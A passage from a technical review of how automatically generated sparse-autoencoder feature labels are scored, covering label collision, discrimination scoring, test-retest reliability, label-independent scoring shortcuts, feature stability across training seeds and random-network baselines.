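Consistency is also the hardest to measure, because the measurement must not depend on the label. *SAEVerbalizer* uses a language model to rate separately how consistent the activations are and how specific the label is. That is the right distinction, but the model reads the label before giving either rating, and a clear label may make a mixed set of passages look more uniform. Intruder detection avoids this because the judge works without the label, looking for the one passage among several that doesn't activate the feature. But a judge may find that passage more easily if a name for the others comes to mind. Controlling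 for consistency would then remove part of the effect being measured, and the estimate of $\beta_1$ would be too low.

An easily named feature may score well because its label is short and simple to apply. Holding label length $L_i$ fixed removes that part of the advantage from $\beta_1$, so researchers should fit the regression both with and without $L_i$ and report the difference.

Any measurement would also have to account for Chen's finding that, in some pipelines, a scorer can do well without using the label. For example, the current version of delphi, an open-source pipeline, always marks the same slot in its incorrect fuzzing items. Points gained this way are unrelated to nameability and would obscure its effect. One check is to score each feature again with another feature's label and see how much the score drops. When Chen did this on windows cut at random from natural text, one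 scorer's correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so nearly all of the original score came from the label.

The design of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) would supply much of the data. Its sample includes 100 randomly chosen active features from each dictionary. Two language models each write a one-sentence description of every feature and test the other's descriptions on separate articles. The test passages include random negatives and harder ones, on which a feature with a similar direction is active. The design would mainly need more labellers, because with only two names per feature, $D_i$ can only be 0 or 1.

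By the standard formula, the study would need only about 200 features for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between naming agreement and score after the controls, or about 800 for a correlation of 0.1.

### Many features with the same label

The nearest evidence is McCann's analysis of the 722 hand-labelled features. The experts used only 235 different labels. 593 features (82%) shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". McCann calls this descriptive collision.

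Each label covers 3.07 features on average, but this figure understates how often features share a label, because most labels occur only once and a few occur very often. McCann's published counts imply that the average feature belongs to a group of more than 20 with the same label.

McCann also measures how far a label narrows down which feature it describes. The measurement is in bits, where one bit is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities, so picking one feature out of eight takes three bits. Suppose four of the eight have the label "plural nouns", two have "she", and the other two each have a unique label. Someone who reads "plural nouns" still has four candidates and needs two more bits. Someone who reads "she" needs one more, and someone who reads a unique label needs none. The average still needed is (4 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0)/8, or 1.25 bits, so the labels supply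 an average of 1.75 of the three bits.

In general, for $N$ features of which $n_a$ have label $a$, the labels supply

$$I(F;A)=\log_2N-\sum_a\frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits, where $F$ stands for the feature and $A$ for its label. For the 722 features, the first term is 9.50 and the second is 2.85. The labels supply 6.65 bits, or 70% of what it would take to identify a feature, and the remaining uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

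If the experts had spread their 235 labels evenly over the features, the labels would have supplied 7.88 bits of information. They supplied 2.85 bits less, and the label "plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of that shortfall.

When there are more things than words, some things must share a word. Lenneberg and Roberts (1955), in *The Language of Experience*, observed this about colour. People can distinguish several million colours, but no known colour vocabulary went much beyond a couple of thousand words. "Green" is still a good word, but someone who hears it doesn't know which green is meant.

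Collision is different from low nameability, and the two may even pull in opposite directions. Naming agreement is about how many names one feature gets from several people. Collision is about how many features get one name. If several people labelled every feature, the information could be written in two ways:

$$I(F;A)=H(F)-H(F\mid A)=H(A)-H(A\mid F)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. $H(F\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the feature once the label is known, which collision increases. $H(A\mid F)$ is the uncertainty about the label once the feature is known, which is high when people disagree about a name. McCann's data have only one label per feature, so $H(A\mid F)$ is always zero and nameability can't be measured from them. A feature for plural nouns would probably score very well on naming agreement but very badly on collision.

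### Why a high detection score doesn't rule out a shared label

A detection score depends only on one feature's label and activations, not on the other features in the dictionary. For example, one hypothetical feature might be active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and another on "stop" in phrases like "bus stop". If both have the label "the word *stop*", and each is active on a tenth of the passages that contain the word, the earlier calculation gives both a balanced accuracy of 0.995. Neither score shows that the label misses the difference between the two features.

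McCann offers a proof that detection scores can't reveal collision. If two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test passages, they must get the same score. This is true but doesn't establish much, because no description of the text could distinguish features that are always active together, so this is hardly a fault in the label. McCann concedes that the assumption is strong, but argues that in practice features with the same label will have similar activations and similar scores.

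How similar the scores are depends on the label. Suppose a feature is active only on plural nouns in algebra, and its label is just "plural nouns". Most 32-token passages contain a plural noun, so the label would wrongly match most of the random negatives and get a poor detection score. It would score better on fuzzing, since many randomly marked tokens aren't plural nouns. As with recall bias, random negatives are least likely to expose the problem when the label names something rare, like a particular word.

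### Discrimination scoring

McCann's proposed remedy is discrimination scoring, the test against neighbouring features mentioned earlier. For a feature $f$, it works as follows:

1. Record on which passages of a reference text each feature is active, as a simple yes or no.
2. Find the $k$ features most similar to $f$ by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of passages where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is.
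3. For each neighbour $g$, draw $m$ pairs of passages. In each pair, one passage activates $f$ but not $g$, and the other activates $g$ but not $f$.
4. Give the scorer the label of $f$ and ask how likely $f$ is to be active on each of the two passages.
5. Count the share of pairs in which the passage that really activates $f$ gets the higher probability, and average this share over the neighbours.

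For the first "stop" feature, a pair might be "I can't believe they won't stop" and "the bus stop was empty". The label "the word *stop*" fits both, so the scorer can only guess, and the score for this neighbour should be about 0.5. With the label "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*", the scorer should get nearly every pair right.

McCann's formula counts a tie as a failure, so a scorer that only answers yes or no would give the broad label a score near 0 here. Counting a tie as half a success would fix this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids most ties in its own tests by using the log odds of "yes" over "no" as the prediction.

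Averaging can also hide a collision. If a label separates its feature perfectly from six neighbours and not at all from two others, its score is still high, at (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/8 = 0.875. Reporting the lowest score for any neighbour would reveal the problem. Also, if $f$ is active wherever $g$ is, step 3 can't produce any pairs, which excludes the case that McCann's proof covers.

The test may take less computation than McCann expects. With four pairs for each of eight neighbours, the scorer judges 64 passages per feature, about as many as the 70 that EleutherAI used for an ordinary detection score. McCann estimates that the test takes 32 times as much computation, but seems to count a whole detection score as a single call to the scorer. The test also requires recording activations for the whole dictionary, but a labelling pipeline already does that.

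McCann also suggests a shortcut called collision-adjusted detection, which divides a label's detection score by the number of features that have the label. It needs no new judgements, but it is too crude to be much use. A label with a score of 0.9 would drop to 0.45 if one other feature had the same label, and to 0.009 if it were "plural nouns". Changing the label to "nouns in the plural" would restore the original score without adding any information about the feature.

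### How far the evidence goes

McCann reports a total of 722 labelled features, but the paper's counts of 470 from Gemma 2 2B and 277 from Pythia 70M, with one duplicate, add up to 746. Even if each of the 24 missing features had a unique label, 79% of the features would still share a label with another feature.

The choice of features matters more. The labels come from the Sparse Feature Circuits project, which examined the features that models use for a few tasks, several of them about grammar, such as matching a verb to its subject. The 15 most common labels all concern singular and plural forms or gender, and they cover 326 of the 722 features. Features chosen for doing similar jobs will get similar labels. The labels supply 80.9% of the possible information for Pythia and 61.8% for Gemma, and McCann attributes the difference largely to the number of Gemma features labelled in the same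 conceptual area. The overall figure of 70% therefore can't be generalised to a whole dictionary.

McCann also pools features from different sites in the model. The paper's text puts the "plural nouns" features in 18 layers, but its table counts 18 combinations of layer and component. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each site. A model that tracks plural nouns as it processes a sentence could have a feature for them at every site, and "plural nouns" might be a good label for each. McCann argues that features in different layers are distinct by definition, but grants that some of the repetition may be harmless. Anyone using the labels would normally know which site a feature came from, which would resolve a good part of the 2.85 bits.

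Knowing the site wouldn't distinguish all the features that share a label. With 101 features at 18 sites, at least one site must have six or more. The clearest cases are less common labels. Ten features are labelled "she", nine "he" and nine "promotes plural verb forms", and each of these groups comes from a single site. The ten "she" features must differ in some way that their label doesn't describe.

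The experts could evidently describe some of the distinctions that the labels left out. In their notes on the "plural nouns" features, they wrote that one was active in scientific contexts, another in several languages, and another mainly on objects inside prepositional phrases. The notes cover only 70 of the 722 features, so it is unknown how many of the other distinctions are as easy to describe.

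McCann hasn't yet measured automatic labels, but expects them to collide more often than the experts' labels, because explainers see fewer passages than the experts did and detection scores don't penalise generic labels. But McCann counts only identical labels as collisions, and an explainer that writes full sentences will seldom write the same one twice. The count would be close to zero even if dozens of the sentences amounted to "plural nouns". Comparing human and automatic labels would require grouping them by meaning.

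McCann also didn't score any of the 722 labels, so the analysis can't show whether features with common labels score higher than others. It doesn't cover features that nobody could label either, because every feature in the collection has a label. The analysis does give good reason to think that a label can score highly and still miss distinctions between features, such as those among the ten features called "she". It is still unknown whether features without an easy name get low scores because they lack one, and the regression would be the most direct way to find out.

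## How much of a low score comes from the test itself?

That regression would need scores that stay roughly the same when someone repeats the test. If a feature scores 0.5 on one sample of passages and 0.7 on the next, we can't learn much from either score about how easy the feature is to name.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how repeatable the scores are. They took features from two models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score called purity, which is high when the passages that fit a label are also the ones with the feature's strongest activations. Then they changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

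- **Corpus.** They used passages from four collections: the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, then Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub.
- **Draw.** Five times, they picked 10 passages at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly, wrote a new label and scored it.
- **Explainer.** Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini each wrote a label from the same passages.
- **Paraphrase.** They reworded each label three times and tested every version on the same passages.

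### Measuring repeatability

Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It compares how much features differ from one another with how much a single feature's score changes between repeats:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If the variance between features is 0.003 and the variance within a feature is 0.001, the ICC is 0.75, and three quarters of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between features. By the usual convention, 0.75 or more is good and anything below 0.5 is poor. In this table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

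| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Rewording a label hardly affects its simulation and detection scores, with ICCs between 0.82 and 0.93. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have raised these ICCs, but paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini gave similar results on Pythia (0.797 and 0.868). Fuzzing scores are much more sensitive to wording.

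A different corpus can change a score for good reasons, because a feature may respond to something that is common in code and rare on Wikipedia. This explanation doesn't apply to a new sample from the same corpus, yet drawing one still lowers the ICC for detection to 0.178 and 0.071.

Van der Ben and colleagues used the same scorer throughout, but a check in *C²R* (2026), a paper on a method of training SAEs, suggests that changing the scorer matters less. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, the new scores correlated with the old ones at above 0.81 for every training method the paper compared.

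### What this means for a single feature

Each detection test used 10 active and 10 inactive passages. When the scorer only answers yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. On Pythia, the standard deviation across features within a draw was between 0.05 and 0.06, so a typical feature's score differed from the average by about one answer.

Suppose a researcher takes the tenth of features with the lowest detection scores on one draw and retests them on another. If scores are roughly normally distributed, an ICC of 0.178 implies that only about 16% of these features would be in the lowest tenth again, compared with 10% by chance. The group's average score would rise from about 0.52 to 0.60, close to the overall average of 0.62. With the Apertus ICC of 0.071, about 12% would be in the lowest tenth again.

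Van der Ben and colleagues found a similar problem at the top of the ranking. On Apertus, the ten features with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as two random sets of ten would. On Pythia, the overlap was about twice what chance would give. This instability was not visible in the mean scores. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws.

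So a single low detection score is very weak evidence that a feature is hard to describe. But the ICC depends on how much the features differ, and most features in this sample had similar scores. The test might still tell features apart in a sample with some excellent labels and some very poor ones, where the ICC would be higher even if the test were no more precise.

### Why simulation came out below zero

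Although a share of variance can't be negative, an estimate of it can be if a feature's scores differ more from draw to draw than the features differ from each other. The average simulation scores on the five draws were 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124 for Pythia, and 0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128 for Apertus. These averages rise and fall together even though the models and features are different, so something about each draw must have moved most of the scores in the same direction. Perhaps each draw took the same positions from every feature's ranked list of 100 passages, but van der Ben and colleagues don't report whether it did.

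Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) warn in *Intraclass correlation* that the one-way ICC is misleading when repeated measurements differ systematically. Van der Ben and colleagues used this form for draws. Approximately removing the shared shift, using their published means and standard deviations, raises the ICC for simulation from negative values to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which is still very poor.

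The shift also affects the paper's most striking example, a Pythia feature for algebraic equations. The feature got almost the same label on all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Subtracting each draw's average leaves four of the five scores between −0.09 and 0.05 and the fifth at 0.46. Much of the range therefore came from differences between the draws, not from this feature.

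Scoring methods may also differ, which is another reason not to apply these figures to every simulation score. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation token by token, but their published prompt has the scorer give one number per passage. If they calculated the correlation from so few numbers, it would vary much more than OpenAI's, which uses every token.

### How many draws would be enough?

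Random error shrinks when someone averages several tests. If one draw has reliability $\rho$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $n$ draws:

$$\rho_n=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Solving for the number of draws needed to reach a target reliability $\rho^*$ gives

$$n=\frac{\rho^*(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-\rho^*)}$$

For detection on Pythia, $\rho$ is 0.178, so reaching 0.75 takes (0.75 × 0.822)/(0.178 × 0.25), or about 14 draws. On Apertus, where $\rho$ is 0.071, it takes about 40.

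| Draws averaged | Reliability, Pythia | Reliability, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval is 10 to 21 draws for Pythia and 20 to over 200 for Apertus.

The formula also assumes that every draw measures the same thing equally precisely and that the errors are independent, which isn't quite true here because all the draws come from the same 100 passages. Forty draws of 10 would use each passage four times on average, so the result would describe those passages very well but wouldn't cover the feature's weaker activations. Because each draw also produces its own label, the average measures how well the pipeline tends to label a feature. Testing whether one particular label is good would require keeping that label fixed and changing only the test passages.

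Averaging may not make the simulation scores more reliable. Putting a negative $\rho$ into the formula gives a negative reliability that gets worse as $n$ grows, which makes no sense. The negative estimate means the study found no stable differences between features that averaging could bring out. Such differences may exist, and scoring all features on matched draws might reveal them, but the data can't be used to estimate reliably how many draws that would take.

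### Scoring without reading the label

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chen tested this by looking for rules that score well on a label test without using the label.

The clearest case comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their labels and scores. Its fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small use 17-token passages cut around the feature's strongest activation. The peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of active passages, so that token is nearly always marked in them, but it is almost never marked in inactive passages. Answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 random features. The language models given the labels averaged 0.838 on the same tests.

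Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and their positions in the inactive passages depend on a guess about which version was used. If those positions were random, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only about half of the runs. A second rule, which only counts marks, doesn't depend on this guess. It scored 0.969, because inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

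OpenAI's simulation data have a similar weakness. They list each neuron's five most active passages first, and a rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else scored an average of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4, using the labels, averaged 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this shortcut. But the result shows that a predictor can score this high just by knowing which passages are active, without identifying which tokens within them are active.

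It is less clear whether scorers use such cues. On Neuronpedia, the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 items per scorer, and the scorers got most of these right. Scorers tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks also worked well, which could mean that they used the count or that some features are easier by either method.

For low-scoring features, the cues matter mainly if they change which features score low. Chen compared the simulation scores of 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages with their scores on natural windows, 64-token extracts cut so that the peak can be anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732. The scores on Neuronpedia's passages correlated less well, at 0.512, with those of a rule that always predicts a peak in the middle. By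 the criterion Chen set in advance, this did not show that the cue reorders features. But the test was not very sensitive. In Chen's trials on artificial rankings, it detected a reordering only once the cue made up 60% to 70% of the score.

### Comparing a label with a shuffled one

Chen's other control gives each feature another feature's label. On the natural windows, Jev scored 0.331 with the true labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both models evidently used the labels.

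A score of 0.2 is about average for Llama 3.1 8B on these passages but well below average for Jev. If a feature's own label scores 0.2 and shuffled labels score 0.01, the label contains information about the feature. If the two scores are about the same over many passages, the label isn't helping the scorer, but the fault could lie with either the label or the feature. Judging whether the feature reflects anything the model learned requires a separate comparison with a randomly initialised network.

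Chen's data also suggest that simulation scores can be much more repeatable than van der Ben and colleagues found. Chen compared halves of each set of Jev's scores to estimate how closely the two sets could agree, and got upper limits of 0.925 and 0.888. These features kept the same label throughout, and Jev predicted every token. The very low ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues found may therefore come partly from relabelling the features and from how they ran their simulations.

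Most of the 49 features had two labels on Neuronpedia, and the two halves of a test set gave different best labels for 25% to 31% of the features. A test can be good enough to rank features but too noisy to pick the best label for a given feature.

### Random error and the advantage of easy names

Random error raises scores as often as it lowers them, whether or not a feature has a familiar name, so by itself it can't explain why easily named features would score higher. Recall bias, however, favours overly broad labels on every draw, so averaging 40 draws would measure that bias more precisely without reducing it.

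Random error changes which features get low scores. With a reliability of 0.178 and normally distributed scores, only about 28% of the features in the lowest tenth on one draw would still be there without random error. The other 72% are more ordinary features that scored low by chance, and many of them could easily look interpretable on inspection. Averaging 14 draws raises the 28% to about 64%. A researcher who wants to study features without words should therefore score the candidates several times before examining any closely.

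The error also makes any real effect of nameability look smaller. Suppose naming agreement has a true correlation of 0.2 with a feature's long-run detection score. With one draw per feature, the observed correlation would be $0.2\times\sqrt{0.178}$, or about 0.08, and the regression would need about 1,100 features instead of 200. Averaging 14 draws per feature would reduce this to about 260 features but take 3,640 draws in total. Scoring more features once each therefore takes fewer draws when the aim is to estimate the average effect. Repeated draws are worthwhile when the aim is to say something about a particular feature.

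All of this assumes that the error is equally large for every feature, which nobody seems to have checked. A feature for days of the week will probably get the same label from any 10 passages. A feature with four unrelated triggers may get a label for chess openings from one sample and for Portuguese surnames from another, so its score would depend more on which passages were sampled. If so, features that are hard to name would have less reliable scores as well as lower ones, and they would need more samples than the average figures suggest.

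## When is a low-scoring feature just noise?

If a feature still scores low after many draws, chance can't explain much of its score. The feature may be noise, with nothing to describe. But researchers use "noise" for several different situations, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

### What "noise" can mean

A feature may be an artefact of dictionary training. Training starts from random weights, and some features may form only because of those particular weights. A second dictionary trained from different random weights would probably lack these features.

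Some artefacts are visible in a single dictionary. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction $w_i$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which it adds to the reconstruction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. The rest have mostly collapsed during training.

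The dictionary can also leave gaps in a real feature's activity. A common design, the TopK SAE, keeps a fixed number of features active at each token. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that a new feature can then become active only if another switches off. A feature for shovels might be active on "a shovel" but not on "a yellow shovel", because a feature for yellow took its place. The label "shovels" would then score lower because of a gap the dictionary created.

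A feature may instead be a mixture of unrelated triggers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, list a feature whose label covers both the word "security" and the abbreviation "oz". A mixture that reappears in every dictionary has some stable basis in the model and isn't noise in the strict sense, but if each dictionary combines the triggers differently, the combination is an artefact.

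A feature may reflect a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. A model's activations at the word "small" differ from those at other words simply because the model received that word as input. An SAE can find this difference, and the resulting feature may well get a high score, even if the difference has no influence on what the model writes.

| Meaning of noise | In a retrained dictionary | Activating passages | Effect of removing the feature |
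|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact of training | Usually missing | Often no clear pattern | Small or inconsistent |
| Mixture of triggers | Present, missing or split up | Several separate groups | May differ between groups |
| Pattern the model doesn't use | Usually present | Clear pattern | Close to none |

These are expectations, and real features can combine them.

### Retraining the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. The two training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

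SAE features come in no particular order, so feature 500 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 500 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched features using the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature exactly one partner to maximize the average similarity of the pairs. They ran it separately on the encoder directions and the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

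By this standard, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a given dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

They also labelled every feature in two of the dictionaries and tested each label on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. The average detection score was 0.72, and half of the features scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Features that recurred in more dictionaries scored higher on average, as one would expect if some of the features that recurred in fewer were artefacts.

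However, a significant fraction of the features found in only one dictionary also scored high. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of 0.10 and a label that scored 0.56. Another unmatched feature, for definite articles and other common words in legal language, scored 0.91. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples for their contrast, so the examples don't show how common such cases are. But a researcher who discarded every unmatched feature would lose some that respond to a clear pattern.

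The share of unmatched features also depends on how researchers build the dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features matched between seeds fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest dictionary also allowed twice as many active features per token. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older SAE design than with TopK. The unmatched share therefore does not measure how much noise a model contains.

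### Does recurrence favour frequent or simple features?

A comparison of two dictionaries provides little evidence about any one feature. If a feature appears in half of all training runs, there is a 50% chance that a second run will miss it, but only a 0.4% chance that eight further runs will all miss it. If it appears in a tenth of runs, the chance that all eight miss it is 43%, so a feature found in only one of nine runs may still recur in later ones.

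Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the chance of recurrence much more precisely by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one of the dictionaries, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in no more than 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and about 10% were unstable.

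Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. A frequent feature affects the average reconstruction error more, so an SAE is more likely to learn it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed this effect on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. For all four designs, nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A rare feature can therefore be real and still be missing from most dictionaries.

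Similarity to neighbouring features can predict recurrence better than frequency does. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict which features of Pythia-70M would recur, using only measurements from one dictionary. Frequency alone gave an AUC of 0.610, where 0.5 is guessing. A feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary gave 0.816, and six measurements together gave 0.869. But Lim and colleagues left out features active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so frequency may matter more among the rarest features.

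The features with the simplest patterns don't seem to be the most likely to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the labels for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones. The explainer might have used "substring" when it couldn't find a better description, but unstable features were also active on a narrower range of tokens, a measurement that doesn't depend on the labels. Unstable features also had lower detection scores, so a feature can have a simple trigger and still score poorly.

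There is another reason why a feature might not recur. Suppose the model uses a three-dimensional region of its activation space, and one dictionary describes the region with these perpendicular directions:

$$(1,0,0),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,1)$$

A second dictionary uses three others, which are also perpendicular:

$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

The two dictionaries span the same region. But the highest similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 2/3, just below the threshold of 0.7, so they appear to have nothing in common.

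Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 that unstable features can be different ways of dividing the same region. The region spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also described the unstable features in the others well. In a simulation, they confined 20 of 100 known features to a single plane in a 32-dimensional space. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost every time. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way. But where one does, a better label for it would help little, because the feature is an arbitrary part of a real region that another training run would divide differently.

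### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Retraining shows whether a feature is stable, but not whether a good score requires the model to have learned anything. To find out, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. They made three kinds of copy:

- In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals.
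- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input.
- In the third, they used the weights that Pythia had before training began.

They also ran a control in which the trained model received a new random embedding every time a token occurred, so its input did not identify the token.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one.

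The control shows that this pipeline doesn't give every dictionary a good score. The randomised networks must contain something that labels can describe, and it seems to be mostly the identity of individual tokens. Even random layers respond similarly each time the same token occurs. One feature in an untrained network was active on "trainers", another on "papers", and one in a randomised copy on "small". Such features are among the easiest to name, and a network can produce them without learning anything.

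Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. In the randomised networks, features with a wider spread tended to score worse. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still scored well. The average score doesn't show this difference. Heap and colleagues stress that they don't claim SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in randomised ones.

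Earlier comparisons had looked better for SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues found that their features consistently outscored baselines such as random directions, even when they tested the labels only on randomly selected text. But outscoring random directions in a trained model doesn't show that the features would also outscore those of a dictionary trained on a network with random weights.

Recurrence distinguished trained networks from randomly initialised ones better than label scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable (recurring) features fell sharply, although detection scores could still be high.

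### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features, with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns freely.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value.
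- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random. Training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold above which each feature is active.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features per dictionary and judged 100 passages for each feature, half of which activated it. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. About 30% of the features scored above 0.7 when the encoder was frozen.

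The 0.88 is less damaging than it looks, because a label score depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and the soft-frozen dictionary's encoder is fully trained. The dictionary's decoder directions aren't very random either. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to any concept the model represents, whereas a random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02.

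The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for labels, because its features are active wherever the model's activations align with a random direction. Surprisingly many of these features get reasonable labels. Related passages produce similar activations in a trained model, so the passages that align most strongly with a random direction may well have something in common. The label then describes a real resemblance between texts, but not a direction that the SAE learned.

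### What follows for a single score

Let $L$ mean that a feature reflects something the model learned, and let $s$ be the result of a label test. By Bayes' rule, the result changes the odds of $L$ as follows:

$$\frac{P(L\mid s)}{P(\text{not }L\mid s)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not }L)}\times\frac{P(s\mid L)}{P(s\mid\text{not }L)}$$

If features with and without learned structure are equally likely to score high, they are also equally likely to score low, so neither a high nor a low score changes the odds that a feature has learned structure. The results for the largest Pythia model come close to this, at least on average.

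In the less extreme case of the frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Suppose 90% of features with learned structure would score that high. A score above 0.7 then triples the odds of learned structure, and a lower score divides them by seven. If the odds start even, the probability of learned structure is 75% after a high score and 12.5% after a low one, so a low score would be fairly good evidence of noise.

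That calculation treats all learned features alike. If learned features without an easy name score above 0.7 only 30% of the time, the fraction for them is again 1, and a low score can't distinguish them from random directions. The test would then be least informative for the features that researchers are most likely to mistake for noise.

### Effects on the model's output

Causal effect is a separate criterion, because measuring it doesn't require a description of the feature. In an ablation, researchers set a feature's activation to zero, put the altered reconstruction back into the model and measure how the model's predictions change. They can also amplify the feature by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the model's activations.

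Gerasimov and colleagues ablated random groups of stable and unstable features in GPT-2, removing four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. Based on average frequencies, this removed about 1.6 times as many activations as ablating the stable group, but it damaged the reconstruction and next-token predictions much less. Most unstable features therefore seem to matter little individually.

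A small average effect doesn't prove that a feature does nothing. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a thousand, and removing it raises the model's prediction error by 0.5 on those tokens. The average error over all text would rise by only 0.0005. Measuring the effect only on tokens where the feature is active avoids this problem.

Finding an effect isn't enough either. For a small change of size $\alpha$ along a direction $d$, the change in any output $y$ is approximately

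$$\Delta y\approx\alpha\,\nabla y\cdot d$$

where $\nabla y$ is the gradient, which shows how sensitive the output is to each activation. Almost any direction, including a random one, has some effect, because few are exactly perpendicular to the gradient. Researchers therefore need to compare a feature with random directions of the same size on the same passages.

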